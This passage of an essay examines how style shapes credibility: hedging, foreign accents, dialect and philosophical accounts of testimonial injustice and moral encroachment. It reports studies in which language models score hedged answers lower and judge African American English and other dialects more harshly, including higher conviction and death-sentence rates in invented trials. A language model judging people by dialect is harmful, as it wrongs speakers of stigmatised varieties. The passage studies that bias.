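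When readers doubt emotive headlines and jurors doubt unemotional complainants, both may be comparing the speaker with their idea of how a truthful person would sound. Hackett, Day and Mohr (2008), in *Expectancy Violation and Perceptions of Rape Victim Credibility*, found that emotional expressiveness had no overall effect on credibility, and that its effect depended on what the participants expected.

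### Hesitant speakers

In *Power of Language* (1978), Conley, O'Barr and Lind studied how witnesses talk, using more than 150 hours of recordings from every criminal trial in a North Carolina court during the summer of 1974. Earlier research outside the courts had linked speaking style to social background and found that style affects what listeners think of a speaker.

In an experiment published the same year, Erickson, O'Barr and colleagues had people judge the same testimony in either a "powerful" style or a "powerless" one, which has many hedges, hesitations and very polite forms. People found witnesses who used the powerful style more credible. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) describes a simulated trial in which speakers with few hedges and hesitations seemed the most authoritative, and style also affected judgements of guilt. But early studies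 didn't show that powerless speech made speakers less persuasive, so a witness may sound less credible without being less persuasive.

Language models also mark answers down for hedging. Kharchenko and colleagues wrote a hedged and a confident answer to each of 100 interview questions and had seven models score them on a five-point scale. The hedged answers averaged 2.61 and the confident ones 3.28, and every model scored the hedged answers lower. The researchers tried to use hedges that wouldn't suggest ignorance. Still, a hedged answer arguably makes a weaker claim, so some of the difference may be fair.

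### Foreign accents

An accent changes how a claim sounds without changing its wording, and usually comes from the speaker's first language. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, played 45 trivia statements to native speakers of American English, who marked each one on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The listeners had recorded some statements themselves, so they knew the speakers were only reading out what an experimenter had written. Ratings averaged 7.59 centimetres when the reader was a native speaker, 6.95 when the reader had a mild accent and 6.84 when the accent was heavy. The gap was about 5 per cent of the line and was based on only 28 listeners.

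Lev-Ari and Keysar think that listeners find accented speech harder to follow and mistake the difficulty for a sign of falsehood. In a second experiment, they told 27 people that this might happen. These listeners rated mildly accented statements as highly as native ones, but still rated heavily accented ones lower.

A 2021 study found a much bigger gap. People heard statements in British and Polish accents and rated them from 0 to 100. Those who had first listened to British voices gave the British-accented statements an average of 60 and the Polish-accented ones 38. For those who had first listened to Polish voices, the averages were 58 and 44. In *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with the same recordings and 216 people. They found no effect of accent, with all four averages between 53 and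 55.

The failed replication doesn't refute the idea that difficulty causes disbelief. Listeners who hadn't practised with Polish voices correctly wrote down 50 of 60 key words in Polish-accented sentences, against 36 in the 2021 study. They had little difficulty, so the theory predicts little disbelief. A different experiment counts against the theory more directly. People tend to believe statements more if they have heard them before, possibly because familiar statements are easier to process. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) found that repetition raised belief by a similar amount for native and foreign accents.

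Prejudice might explain some of the differences between studies. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* summarises research showing that people judge accents more harshly when they associate them with a stigmatised group. But in Barlow and colleagues' study, people who held more negative stereotypes of Polish migrants rated all the statements lower, not especially the Polish-accented ones. In Kuyucu's (2025) master's thesis, *Telaffuzda Kaybolmak*, listeners rated speakers with non-standard accents as more truthful, apparently because they seemed warmer. An accent can clearly affect belief, but nobody can predict how much or in which direction.

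### Dialect and language models

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 language models, the newest of them a 2023 version of GPT-4. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard version. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version began "I am so happy". They also used unpaired tweets in the two dialects. The prompts never mentioned race.

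In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, language models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, the models sentenced 27.7 per cent of the first group to death and 22.8 per cent of the second. A remark about a bad dream, for example, has no bearing on guilt, so the differences reflect the dialect or, where the tweets in the two dialects didn't match in meaning, possibly the topic.

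When Hofmann and colleagues asked language models directly about African Americans, the newer models gave favourable descriptions. Larger models were more prejudiced against African American English than smaller ones, and training on human feedback made the models' open stereotypes more positive without clearly changing the hidden ones.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) have since found similar prejudice in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, they had three models rate versions of the same tweets in two dialects for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When a model saw the versions separately, the gap between dialects was usually small to moderate. When it saw both together, as it might when ranking job applicants, the gap grew, by about half for DeepSeek-V3. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the comparison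 more biased. This may not contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who named the racial group rather than the dialect.

Kondapally and colleagues also trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. When the model was given the versions separately, this training narrowed the average gap for about half the traits but widened it for others. The results were inconsistent when it was given both versions together.

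The prejudice isn't limited to African American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found bias on every trait tested except friendliness. Abdullah and Orji put 260 sentences into four varieties of English and measured how strongly ten models associated each variety with words describing a good or bad tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten treated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin less favourably than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than the American standard for tenants but worse for closer relationships. Since both Nigerian varieties point to the same nationality, the difference between them suggests that the models respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to its speakers' identity. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them.

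These experiments measure the models' impressions of speakers, not whether the models believe what the speakers claim. Hofmann and colleagues cite a human experiment that comes closer to measuring belief. Listeners found a Black speaker less trustworthy and more criminal when the speaker gave an alibi in African American English than in standard English.

### Prejudice and rhetorical disadvantage

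Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with dismissing a true claim because of how its speaker talks, apart from the listener's false belief. Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, who defends monitoring speakers) calls one such wrong testimonial injustice. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she says it occurs when prejudice makes a listener give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her best-known example is Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whom a white jury in 1930s Alabama refuses to believe. The jury wrongs him in his capacity as someone who knows things.

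Fricker wants listeners to notice when prejudice may be lowering their trust and to raise it again. The accent experiments suggest this is hard, since forewarned listeners corrected for mild accents but not for heavy ones.

Fricker's definition also excludes listeners who aren't prejudiced. She describes a responsible listener who takes a shy man for a liar because he avoids eye contact, and she calls this an innocent error. Yet eye contact is unrelated to lying, so the listener relied on a false belief about how honest people behave. The Hillside clerk may not be prejudiced against Riverside people either, but she still dismisses six in ten of their true claims. Fricker's defenders can say the clerk becomes blameworthy if she learns about the difference and doesn't adjust, but her errors harm the Riverside speakers just as much before she learns about it.

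Govier (1993), in *When Logic Meets Politics*, distinguishes normative credibility, which is how much a person deserves to be believed, from rhetorical credibility, which is how much the person is actually believed. The distinction doesn't depend on prejudice. White men who dress well, speak in a low voice without an accent and seem unemotional tend to have more rhetorical credibility than others.

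Govier's examples show that the damage can begin before a listener considers whether a claim is true. A woman in her early seventies, who normally hiked and skied, told her doctor that she had been ill. The doctor took this for an old person's grumbling and told her to watch less television and be more active. The doctor had barely noticed that the woman was making a claim, so she hadn't judged it to be false.

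Govier rejects coaching people to sound more credible, except perhaps in settings such as a courtroom, because it puts the burden of correction on people already at a disadvantage. She also rejects giving them extra credibility. In 1991, when the law professor Anita Hill accused Clarence Thomas, a nominee to the US Supreme Court, of sexual harassment, listeners had to disbelieve either a Black woman or a Black man, so they couldn't give extra credibility to both.

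She proposes that we presume people are honest and competent about their own experience unless there is clear evidence that they aren't. Evidence about a group doesn't count, so "many old people are confused" is no reason to doubt a particular old person.

It is hard to say what counts as evidence about an individual. A witness who contradicts herself loses credibility only because people who contradict themselves are often wrong, which is a generalisation about a group. Govier admits in a note that she can't settle the technicalities. One of her own stories also fits her rule badly. Her three-year-old son said the children at his daycare drank tea, and she assumed he was confused, but he was right, because the daycare served camomile. She still calls her assumption sensible because he was so young, but his age is the kind of evidence her rule forbids.

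### Anger and tone policing

Alison Bailey, in *On Anger, Silence, and Epistemic Injustice* (2018), describes a spiral in which listeners dismiss what someone says, the person gets angry about being dismissed, and listeners treat the anger as another reason not to listen. People call that last step tone policing.

The invented figures show how such a spiral could destroy most of the evidence that listeners think they get from tone. Suppose the clerk ignores half the Hillside people who make neutral claims, and everyone ignored returns and repeats their claim in loaded language. The share of loaded claims rises from 20 to 60 per cent among the true ones and from 60 to 80 per cent among the false ones, matching Riverside's figures. Tone's likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.3 solely because of how the clerk treated people.

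But the people making false claims came back angry too, so coming back angry doesn't show that someone was right. Also, not every request for calm is an attempt to silence someone. The chair of a public meeting may ask a man to stop shouting because he is frightening others out of speaking.

Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it does the angry person no good. If we tell victims to calm down for their own sake, we may force them to choose between responding as the injustice deserves and getting what they need. She considers having to make that choice a further injustice.

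Her argument supports hearing an angry person out without first demanding that they calm down, but it doesn't help a listener decide whom to believe. Anger about a wrong is fitting only if the wrong happened, which may be what the listener is trying to find out, and someone who is sincerely mistaken can sound just as angry.

### Should the stakes raise the bar for belief?

Rima Basu, Renée Jorgensen Bolinger and Sarah Moss defend versions of moral encroachment, the view that what is morally at stake affects how much evidence a belief needs. On this view, being 95 per cent sure may be enough to justify believing that a parcel will arrive today, but not that a neighbour is a thief.

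Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), discusses a waiter who uses accurate statistics about tipping to predict that a Black diner will tip badly. She thinks this belief can wrong the diner, whatever the waiter does about it. Bolinger's *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Racial) Generalizations* (2020) concerns acceptance, which means treating something as settled when deciding what to think or do next. Moss, in *Moral Encroachment* (2018), considers degrees of confidence as well as outright belief.

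Tone alone would seldom meet even the ordinary standard of 95 per cent certainty that a claim is false. With a likelihood ratio of 3, loaded wording makes a listener that sure only if the listener was already 86 per cent sure. If the stakes raise the standard to 99 per cent, the listener must already have been 97 per cent sure.

A serious difficulty is that a mistake in either direction can wrong someone. Disbelieving a woman who has truthfully reported an assault wrongs her, and believing a false report wrongs the man she accuses. If these stakes mean that both beliefs need extra evidence, a listener may have to believe neither, which in a criminal trial favours the defendant. There may be good reasons to favour him, but they concern punishment and don't show that the woman is less likely to be telling the truth.

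Georgi Gardiner argues in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. She thinks that when a belief about someone seems wrongful, the believer has usually also handled the evidence badly. The clerk's case fits this view well. Three quarters of the loaded claims from Hillside are true, so the clerk can see from the evidence alone that she shouldn't dismiss them.

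It fits a careful listener less well. Suppose the clerk uses the right figures and gives an honest Hillside woman a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, only because she said "shameless". The clerk has made no mistake with the evidence, but the woman may still resent the estimate. Gardiner's side can answer that she has a complaint only if the clerk then treats her badly. Basu would say that people also care what others believe about them.

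### Generalisations outside their range

Jessie Munton, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), locates the fault in how people use accurate statistics. Someone who learns a statistic also forms an idea, usually without noticing, of where else it will hold, and that idea can be wrong even when the statistic is right. The clerk's figures for Hillside are correct, but she is wrong to expect them to hold in Riverside.

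Her account explains how an accurate, unprejudiced listener can go wrong, and it doesn't require a different standard of evidence for sensitive subjects. The same fault occurs when a doctor applies average results for adults to a child, or when a language model trained on one collection of text is used to judge people who write differently.

It is less helpful when the statistic does hold. The honest Hillside woman belongs to the group that produced the 25 per cent figure, and the clerk applies it only to that group. If she has a complaint, it must rest on something else. The reference class problem also makes the proper range hard to identify.

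### When the cue really is informative

Groups sometimes differ in how often they are wrong. Suppose newcomers to a city misread the bus timetable more often than residents because it isn't in their first language, so 20 per cent of their reports about buses are false, compared with 10 per cent of residents' reports. Newcomers write 80 per cent of their reports in non-standard English and residents write 20 per cent of theirs that way, but within each group, style is unrelated to whether a report is false. If the council gets 100 reports from each group, 18 per cent of the non-standard reports are false, compared with 12 per cent of the standard ones.

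A clerk who can't tell who wrote a report is slightly wrong to believe that both styles are equally reliable. But style is informative only because it suggests who the writer is, as it did with the careful and careless publishers. The publishers were responsible for their own records, whereas a newcomer who reads the timetable perfectly well isn't responsible for other newcomers' errors. So the newcomer has a complaint about being judged by style that a publisher wouldn't have, even though the arithmetic is the same.

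The clerk can keep her estimates accurate and still treat the writers alike. The gap between 12 and 18 per cent affects her decision only if her threshold for dismissing a report lies between the two. That would be a strange threshold, because 82 per cent of the reports she dismissed would be true.

Getting more evidence helps more than adjusting beliefs. As with the two publishers, checking shrinks the gap between the two kinds of report. If a call to the bus depot exposed 80 per cent of false reports and rejected no true ones, about 4 per cent of the remaining non-standard reports would be false, and 3 per cent of the standard ones. But the clerk should call about every report, or choose which to check by something other than style. If she asks only people who write non-standard English for proof, honest newcomers will do most of the extra work.

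When a claim can't be checked, as when one person's word stands against another's, the remaining options are weaker. Warnings only partly corrected listeners' reactions to accents, and retraining only partly corrected a model's reactions to dialect. A court could give jurors a transcript instead of a recording, which would hide the accent but not the dialect. Translating the testimony into standard English would hide the dialect too, but the account would then depend on the translator. Abdullah and Orji cite a 2019 study in which official court transcribers, who only had to write down what they heard, made enough errors in recording African American English to distort the legal record.
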